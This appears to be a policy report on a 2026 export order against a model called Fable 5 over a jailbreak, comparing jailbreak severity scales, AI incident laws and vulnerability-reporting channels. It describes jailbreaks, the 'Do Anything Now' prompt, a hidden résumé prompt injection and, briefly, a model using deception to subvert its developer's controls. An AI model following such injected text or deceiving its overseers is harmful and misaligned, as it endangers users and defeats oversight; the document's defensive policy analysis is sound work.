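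Practitioners of ordinary software security avoid most of this trouble by judging separately whether a flaw exists and how severe it is. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon found a real bypass of very low severity, which warrants a bug report and a patch. Scoring severity is harder, and Anthropic and several partners have begun drafting a common scale for it.

Warner's bill, introduced three weeks after service resumed, has elements of both tests. One of its examples of a vulnerability is an attack that "circumvents" safety mechanisms. That example does not require anything dangerous to get through, so the Amazon technique would fit it, though the technique would still have to meet the bill's general definition of a vulnerability. The bill's definition of a safety incident requires a material increase in risk, and if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the technique caused no such increase.

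Anthropic's three categories also have a weakness, because the company itself decides where one ends and the next begins. On June 30 it wrote that it considered the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far minor. Yet on the day of the release, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute had announced that his team was making "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. According to his account, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the team had a jailbreak within hours that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps as an agent.

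That does not sound minor. Davies may use "malicious" for things Anthropic would call ambiguous, or the company may have closed the hole before it wrote, but an outsider cannot tell which. SiliconANGLE suggested that the British work might have prompted the order, but it also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's findings were what had alarmed the Commerce Department. The British finding looks more alarming on paper, but it seems to have had less effect on US officials than Amazon's, which involved a prompt asking a model to fix code.

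### Acting without an agreed definition

Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action. It has an interest in saying so, but the way the ban ended supports its complaint. According to the company, Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Three days into the ban, Axios reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that a solution might come down to an "attitude fix" after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". When Lutnick announced the end of the controls on Fable 5, he said that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, but he did not say what justified the approval.

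Other developers therefore cannot tell from the case how well their own safeguards must resist jailbreaks. Anthropic warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if any bypass were enough to trigger an order, since testers can probably find a minor one in every model. But the official who spoke to Axios limited the concern to models at least as capable as Mythos. By that standard, even a universal jailbreak of a weaker model would not matter to the government.

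The license requirement for foreigners also did not match the flaw very well. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, Americans could still have used Amazon's technique. Because it could not, people with no interest in hacking lost the model too. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. The new classifier fit the flaw much better because it dealt with the behavior described in the report, regardless of the user's nationality.

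Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. He said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary arrangements in the president's June 2 executive order. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. OpenAI had already limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, the day of the partial exemption. It did so at the government's request, and said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

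The need for speed is a fair argument for a power like this one. If a government learned that attackers were already using a real universal jailbreak, it could not wait for the industry to agree on definitions. But speed does not explain why the letter did not specify which behavior Fable 5 had to stop, or what test would show that it had stopped, since either would have fitted in a paragraph.

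## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

For nearly three weeks in June 2026, US officials and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous a bypass was, and they had no common scale for rating it. CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, can be used to score a jailbreak, but the score has very little to do with how dangerous the jailbreak is.

### CVSS applied to a jailbreak

Version 3.1 of CVSS, which many organizations still use, is simple enough to work through by hand. For a flaw whose effects stay inside one system, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10:

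- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)). C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × the product of four numbers, which describe where the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, what kind of account it needs and whether another person has to do something.

If the impact is 0, the whole score is 0.

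Suppose a subscriber has a prompt that reliably jailbreaks a chatbot. The attack works over the internet (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), requires only an ordinary account (0.62) and needs no action from anyone else (0.85), so its exploitability score is about 2.84. The rest of the severity score depends on whether the assessor thinks a jailbreak damages the model's integrity.

| Assessor's view of the jailbreak | Impact | CVSS score |
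|---|---|---|
| Damages none of the three properties | 0 | 0 |
| Low damage to integrity | 1.41 | 4.3 |
| High damage to integrity | 3.60 | 6.5 |

Under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an assessor who takes the conventional view that a jailbreak alters nothing has to give a score of zero to a prompt that produces instructions for a nerve agent. An assessor who reads integrity broadly enough to count a jailbreak as a violation can score that prompt at 6.5, but can give the same score to a prompt that produces a rude poem, because the formula doesn't account for what the answer lets someone do. CVSS works much better for indirect prompt injection. Microsoft gave a score of 9.3 to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract a Copilot user's files by sending an email.

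Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the current version, helps only a little in rating jailbreaks. It scores damage to other systems separately, and an organization can raise the score it gives a flaw if a loss of integrity or availability in those systems could injure people. This works for a flaw that lets an attacker tamper with a hospital's infusion pumps, but not for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon, because the weapon can work without any computer system failing.

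### Measuring what an attacker gains

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The draft replaces damage to the system with capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. An assessor gives points on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far one successful jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing scanners, public exploit programs and similar resources. The top score is 4, for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output scores lower, because an attacker who has to pick out the parts that work is still supplying the expertise.
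- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets full points. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

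Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at working with language models. If a jailbreak took an hour of delicate prompting but got the model to write an exploit that no human expert could write, it would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization.

The assessor adds up the points to get one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

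Two rules override the arithmetic. Under the first, if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. One reason for such a rule is mathematical. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, which gives zero if any of them is zero. Adding points doesn't have this property, so without the rule a well-known prompt with no capability gain could still get a substantial total from the other three axes.

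The other rule makes the calculated level a minimum. An assessor may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic's suggested reasons for raising it include:

- output that is alarming by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software;
- a weakness that will take a long time to fix;
- a combination with other open findings that is worse than each alone.

This stops a developer from quietly lowering the final severity rating of a jailbreak of its own system, though the developer may have chosen the four scores that went into the total.

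Unless the capability gain is zero, a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain. A well-known trick that helps attackers slightly can therefore get the same rating as a secret technique that helps them a great deal. That is reasonable for a team deciding what to patch this week, since people may already be using the well-known trick. The rating is less useful to a government trying to judge how much harm the secret technique could do if it leaked.

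### The same jailbreak in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale by imagining that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have done this in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been enormously valuable to an attacker then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain. Scoring therefore stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

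Suppose, to apply the rules more fully, that the technique finds Log4Shell and nothing else.

| Step | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Above 0, since nothing else finds the flaw | 0 |
| Breadth | 0, since it works on one vulnerability | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Depend on the technique | Not scored |
| Power to raise the level | Applies, since the flaw is unknown, critical and in widely used software | No calculated total left to raise |
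| Result | At least the calculated level | CJS-0 |

A technique that found only Log4Shell, disclosed in 2021, would get no points for breadth, although it was among the worst flaws ever found. Under the draft, an assessor can therefore raise the level for such a discovery even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10, the figure IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives, and FIRST describes the base measures as constant over time. That score rates the flaw in Log4j, which is as bad as ever on a server that nobody has updated. The CJS level instead rates a jailbreak that finds the flaw, and finding it is no longer an achievement. Anthropic points out that the model did the same thing in each case and only the baseline changed.

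### The industry's common framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. Like the July draft, version 1.0 covers only cyber jailbreaks and has four scores, each from 0 to 3.

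| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model running without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
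| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. An assessor adds the two to get a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling on that rating. Under plain addition, an effortless, versatile and widely known prompt that gave attackers nothing new would score 9 of 12 points, so the ceiling keeps its rating down. A secret technique that restored a model's full attacking ability, but needed an expert and worked on only one target, would score just 3, so the floor keeps its rating up.

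Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but has not confirmed that Anthropic helped write the newer one. The main change is how much capability gain counts. In the July document, it overrode the other scores only when it was zero, so a jailbreak with a small gain could still get a higher rating for being public and easy to use. The ceiling should now limit how much those factors can raise the rating.

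Under the new definition of a 3, a jailbreak of a weaker model can qualify as both a 3 and a 0. The definition of a 3 compares the jailbroken model with one that has no safeguards, while the definition of a 0 compares it with everything else on the market. These definitions don't overlap for a model as strong as Fable 5, but a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a mediocre model meets the first, and also meets the second if other tools can do the same work. An assessor would presumably choose 0, since the framework is meant to disregard jailbreaks that add nothing.

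The Forum stresses that a rating of 0 does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. Developers should handle such cases through the platform's own policies and standard cybersecurity ratings. This works if the jailbreak also leaks someone's data. If it only produces forbidden text, it may well also score 0 under CVSS, the standard cybersecurity rating.

An older scale leaves out the comparison with existing tools altogether. 0DIN, a program Mozilla started to pay people who report flaws in AI models, uses this formula, which 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* explains:

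score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average quality of the output)

In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output of 80% quality, scores 6.95. The quality tests check whether instructions for making fentanyl or a nerve agent include details such as the right ingredients and temperatures. Another measures how much of the opening chapter of the first *Harry Potter* book the model reproduces word for word.

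The formula gives all these subjects the same weight. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every model but for only one subject gets no points for subjects and scores 7, whether that subject is nerve agents or *Harry Potter*. This matters less for 0DIN than it would for a government, because 0DIN uses the formula to sort hundreds of submissions a month and mainly wants to know how good each trick is. 0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model other than Grok, Mistral and Cohere's Command R, because it considers those three too willing to break content rules.

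### A baseline that moves

The most important choice in Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework is to compare a jailbreak with the tools already available. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the jailbreak adds little to what they can do unless the model's attack is better than the ones on sale. The comparison also helps developers that block harmless coding questions as a precaution, because without it they would have to treat every failure of the block as an emergency.

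The comparison with other models also accounts for the fact that an attacker who cannot get past Fable 5 can try another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that, because attackers can switch, the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest frontier models people can reach. A rating that ignored the alternatives would exaggerate how much another patch to a single model could achieve.

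Anthropic applies the same idea in Fable 5's safeguards. It wants the classifiers to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and regards finding easier ones as low-risk. As competing models improve, more of the vulnerabilities Fable 5 can find fall into the low-risk group. But Anthropic prohibits some uses however common they are, including ransomware and attacks that take a service offline. A jailbreak could therefore get Fable 5 to do something in this strictest category and still score zero for capability gain, if criminals already had software that did it equally well.

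The baseline can shift abruptly, as it did with a model release in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model from Zhipu can build complete working exploits by itself. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Its researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had separately assessed the model's cyber capabilities twelve days earlier.

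If GLM-5.3 counts as an available tool, some jailbreaks of Fable 5 became less severe when Zhipu published it, even though Fable 5 had not changed. The size of the drop depends on how much more capable Fable 5 is than GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Its release therefore put the public in more danger, but it should also have lowered the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

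That outcome is defensible if a rating is supposed to measure only what one jailbreak adds. It is harder to defend when two systems are equally vulnerable. Suppose two companies each offer a hosted model with the same cyber skills, and each model has a jailbreak that anyone can use. Assessors following the rule would give each jailbreak zero, because attackers can get the same help from the other model. Both companies could then say that their jailbreak is merely informational, even though attackers could use either model for cyberattacks. Neither company would make the public much safer by repairing its model alone, but repairing both would remove the capability.

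A jailbreak's rating can also rise without any change to the model it targets. If one of those companies fixes its model, the jailbreak for the other's model becomes the attacker's best option, so its rating should go up.

Assessors could avoid this circularity with a narrower baseline, counting a tool only if attackers would still have it after every company had repaired its hosted models. GLM-5.3 would count, because people have already downloaded it, and so would published hacking software. The two jailbroken models would not count, so the availability of one could not lower the severity rating of the other. However, this baseline would overstate the immediate effect of repairing a single model, and an official deciding whether that model must be taken offline tonight needs an accurate estimate of that effect.

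In CVSS, FIRST puts the constant qualities of a flaw in one group of measures and the current threat in another. A jailbreak rating could likewise have a fixed part, for how much of the model's restricted ability the technique releases, and a dated part, for what attackers gain over a named list of other tools. The Forum's definition of a 3 for capability gain is already close to the fixed part. With the list attached, a reader two years later could see whether a zero meant that the safeguard had held up fairly well or that the other tools had weaker safeguards.

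Assessors also have to decide whose existing tools to compare the model with. An experienced criminal may gain nothing from a model that assembles public hacking software into a working attack, while an untrained teenager gains a great deal. Anthropic's draft gives the most points for output that helps experts. Mitchell reports that a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task, which would cover some of the help to novices. But a thousand novices who each get a little help may together do more harm than one expert who gets help, and the axes don't account for the number of people involved.

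The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the difficulty of choosing a baseline a "baselining challenge" and an open question, and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonizing their practices. The new framework harmonizes the scores, but companies that compare their models with different lists of tools can still rate the same jailbreak differently.

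### Who does the rating, and what it leaves out

Developers wrote both cyber scales and would often be the ones applying them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, warns that this will damage the ratings' credibility and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, maintain the framework. OWASP is already developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in who maintains the framework, though Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and CISA are also represented in the project.

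According to Anthropic's evidence, the technique that led to the June export order gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so it would rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. Officials who thought the technique had unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it differently, and neither side could have used the scale to determine who was right about the capabilities.

A developer's score for a jailbreak is harder for outsiders to check than a software maker's CVSS score for its own flaw. This weakens the usual defense of self-scoring, which is that software makers have long done it under CVSS and that published criteria let outsiders check the result. Anyone with a copy of Log4j could test Log4Shell, but to verify a 3 for capability gain under the Forum's framework, an outsider would have to compare the jailbroken model with the same model running without safeguards. Usually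 only the developer and a few partners have that version. A government institute with access to it could publish a second score beside the developer's, which would at least make disagreements visible.

The scales also have the weakness of rating a technique without considering where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is completely different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that controls a company's live systems. Microsoft takes a similar view, according to Kumari, and holds that severity should depend on consequences such as unauthorized access or automated actions, not on the technique alone. CVSS has a group of measures that let each organization adjust for its own circumstances, but most organizations never made those adjustments, and Resilient Cyber expects the same to happen with jailbreaks.

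The omission is less serious for agents, because CVSS can score the damage when a jailbroken agent corrupts its owner's database. A company could use CVSS to rate harm to its own systems and a jailbreak scale to rate harm to everyone else, as long as nobody assumes that a jailbreak is harmless because it scores zero on one of them.

CVSS also shows the risk of basing rules on a severity score. US agencies used to set repair deadlines by CVSS score, and many private companies copied them. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that picking flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking at random, largely because the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that gives more weight to circumstances. The new jailbreak scales have a similar gap, because they measure how easily someone could find and use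 a technique but not whether anyone is using it.

Because the CJS covers only cyberattacks, it leaves out some of the most serious harms. Jailbreaks often work across subjects. Users could add "Do Anything Now", an early ChatGPT prompt, to almost any forbidden request, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. A technique that produced both malware and instructions for a nerve agent would get a CJS level based only on the malware, and if it produced only the nerve agent instructions, it would get no level.

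Starting with cyberattacks is still sensible, because assessors can measure the gain directly. They can give two models the same vulnerable program and see which one breaks in. Nobody can responsibly test chemical weapons instructions by following them, so a scale for those would have to rely on experts' opinions of the text or tests of harmless substitutes. The baseline would also be harder to establish. Assessors can buy or download most hacking tools and try them, but much of the knowledge in state weapons programs is secret, and a full list of what is publicly available would be dangerous to publish.

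## What developers must fix and report, and how outsiders can reach them

Rating a jailbreak as critical does not oblige anyone to fix it, or even to answer the person who found it. Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets expert help with chemical weapons from a leading hosted chatbot, and she tells the developer before anyone has misused it. Most laws on AI incidents would not require the developer to report the jailbreak to a government, because nobody has been hurt yet. The strongest duty to fix it is in EU law, and it applies only to the most powerful models.

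### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems with risky uses and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans. They must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. A jailbreak fits this wording more easily than it fits Warner's bill, because altering an output is enough. But Article 15 has the same uncertainty about whether a paying user is a third party, and a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could ask it about weapons. A much clearer case is a job applicant who hides white text in a résumé telling the screening system to rank it first. The duty does not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to December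 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules.

Article 55 is more useful to the researcher. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test such a model by attacking it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect the model with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

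The researcher's jailbreak is not a serious incident under the act, because a serious incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to a result such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a recipe that nobody has used has led to none of these. The duty to mitigate risks applies even if no such harm has occurred. A developer that knew about a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons and did not fix it would struggle to show that it was mitigating the risk.

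EU lawmakers also treated defeating a safeguard as a security matter. Recital 115, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says cybersecurity protection for these models should consider "circumvention of safety measures", along with model theft and unauthorized access. Recitals guide how courts read an act but impose no duties themselves. Warner's clause would treat circumvention similarly in US law.

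Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. That chapter requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code treats this as a safety measure, while its separate commitment on security mostly covers protecting the weights. The recital classifies jailbreaks differently, but developers who signed the code must address them under either classification.

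Signatories also file a report on each model with the EU's AI Office, explaining why they consider its systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The researcher's jailbreak could easily undermine it if the explanation relied on the chatbot refusing to help with chemical weapons. A government could then learn of the jailbreak from the updated report before anyone was harmed. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 probably wouldn't have required an update, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work.

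### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as something that could harm network and information systems, their users "and other persons". Those last words probably refer to people who suffer when an attack hits a computer system, such as the patients of a hacked hospital. They might also include the victims of a chemical weapon built with a chatbot's help, who may never have used the chatbot themselves.

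A bigger obstacle is that the act regulates products, and a hosted model is usually a service. A remote service counts as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed the service or took responsibility for its design, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A developer's own phone app should meet this test, since a chatbot app can do very little without the model. The same model is probably outside the act when people reach it through a website or connect their own software to it. The act could therefore cover the flaw exposed by the researcher's prompt if she typed it into the app, but not if she typed it into a browser.

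Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The duty applies only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, and the act's recitals exclude flaws found in good-faith testing. The researcher's jailbreak would therefore not trigger a notice even if she found it in the app. If a criminal then used the same prompt there, the developer might have 24 hours to send the early warning, assuming the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

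Manufacturers do not have to fix vulnerabilities under the act until December 11, 2027, when they must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure.

### The US clearinghouse and the British code

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones found and help distribute patches, rather than to collect reports of flaws in AI. AI is mainly the tool used to find the vulnerabilities. In July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it had begun taking in vulnerabilities.

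Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily and have no duty to report, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA guidance to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosures. VINCE is the online platform where the CERT Coordination Center, which published two jailbreaks in 2025, handles reports of flaws. The researcher therefore has little reason to contact Gold Eagle, although nothing in the order stops officials from accepting her report.

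The same order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to certain models. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models are covered, and the order does not call for any assessment of how well their safeguards resist attack. It also bars using the section on the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. No part of the order would require the developer to fix the researcher's jailbreak.

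Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary too. It asks developers to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, to provide security updates where possible, and to retest a system after a major update as if it were new. The last recommendation suits jailbreaks, because a new version of a model can lose protections the old one had. But the code is about the security of AI systems, and its examples of attacks include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A developer could follow it and still decide that the researcher had found a content problem, which the code does not cover.

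### What US states count as an incident

Three states have passed laws that require the developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to the weights, or changing or stealing them, if this causes death or bodily injury;
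- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real;
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Giving expert-level help with a chemical weapon is one way this could happen.

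The researcher's jailbreak fits none of the four categories. Three require actual harm. The fourth does not, but it requires the model to deceive its developer, and in a jailbreak the user deceives the model. California therefore requires a report of an incident that causes no harm when a model undermines its controls, but not when a person does. This distinction is hard to justify by the size of the danger, since a reliable jailbreak for chemical weapons could be worse than a model that hid something from its engineers. Legislators may have feared too many reports about trivial jailbreaks, but the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk would have excluded most of them.

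SB 53 avoids a problem in the industry's severity scales, under which two equally dangerous jailbreaks can each reduce the other's rating to zero. The law disregards a risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its chatbot's weapons instructions by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones.

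New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would probably have covered the researcher's jailbreak. Its list of safety incidents included the critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorized use of a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, another Wiley Rein alert, reports that the governor negotiated amendments and signed the last of them on March 27, 2026. These brought the act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers gained more consistent rules across the two states, but the amendments appear to have removed the wording that best fitted jailbreaks.

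Illinois followed with SB 315. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* probably describes the reporting duty too broadly when it lists "any incident signaling a materially increased catastrophic risk" among the events that developers must report, which would include the researcher's jailbreak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core requirements are substantially the same as California's and New York's, and California's text applies the phrase about increased risk only to deceptive models. Davis Wright Tremaine also says the core duties start on January 1, 2028, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says developers must begin filing disclosure statements a year earlier.

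| Law | Who receives the report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | A state agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief that it happened |

The source for the New York deadline is Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California and Illinois shorten their deadlines to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

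Members of the public can also report incidents in California and, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, in New York. This is of limited help to the researcher because both states ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and hers does not qualify. California's emergency office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

SB 53 could still apply to the jailbreak indirectly. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If the developer promises in its framework to keep weapons safeguards effective, ignoring the researcher's report could break that promise. The strength of this duty depends on the developer's own wording, so developers have a reason to promise little. Illinois adds a check by requiring independent audits, because auditors can ask what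 happened to the reports a company received.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a company read the researcher's report and then announced that its safeguards had no known universal jailbreaks, it could not easily claim good faith.

### Where to send a jailbreak

California requires a developer's transparency report to include a way for a person to communicate with the company, but does not require the company to reply. In October 2025, before the law took effect, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 essay on how companies handle such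 reports. The company's bounty program, which pays people who report flaws, had excluded "model issues" and directed reports of them to the address he used.

Barton-Cooper works at MATS Research, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have a professional interest in better reporting channels, but they also know how the existing ones work in practice. They found these arrangements:

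| Company and subject | Where a report can go | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | A program open to anyone | Unpaid, no confidentiality agreement, publication after coordinating the timing |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty program | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI, the same weapons | A bounty program | Acceptance and a confidentiality agreement |
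| Google | Buttons in the product | No way to follow what happens to the report |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No stated commitment to respond |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its program for security flaws. The researcher with the chemical weapons jailbreak would do best to apply to Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty program, if that company made the affected model and its program was open.

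The companies' pages mostly support this account. Anthropic announced its cyber program, which covers only jailbreaks of Fable 5, in the same post as its draft severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the program because of government pressure over that model, not because cyberattacks are worse than chemical weapons. The timing supports their view, since the program appeared just after the export order ended. But cyber jailbreaks are also easier to discuss openly. Once a software flaw is patched, a company can let a researcher publish how someone got a model to find it, while instructions for a nerve agent stay dangerous indefinitely.

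Their claim that researchers outside the bounty programs have no safe way to disclose a weapons jailbreak holds only for reports made directly to the developer. The CERT Coordination Center accepts reports about any system and passes them on, as it did with the two jailbreaks in 2025. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that few AI researchers know about this option. They surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and discussed the problem with 49 experts from 32 organizations. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels either.

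The surveyed channels also have little in common. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. The form from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form had seven. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the exact model version and whether the person reporting the problem reached it through a website, an app or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. A developer that has only the name could spend days testing a version that does not have the problem.

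### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a post from 2024, gives three reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of the company's bounty program:

1. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so it is hard to assess the impact on users.
2. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same.
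3. A model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, and eliminating them all may be impossible.

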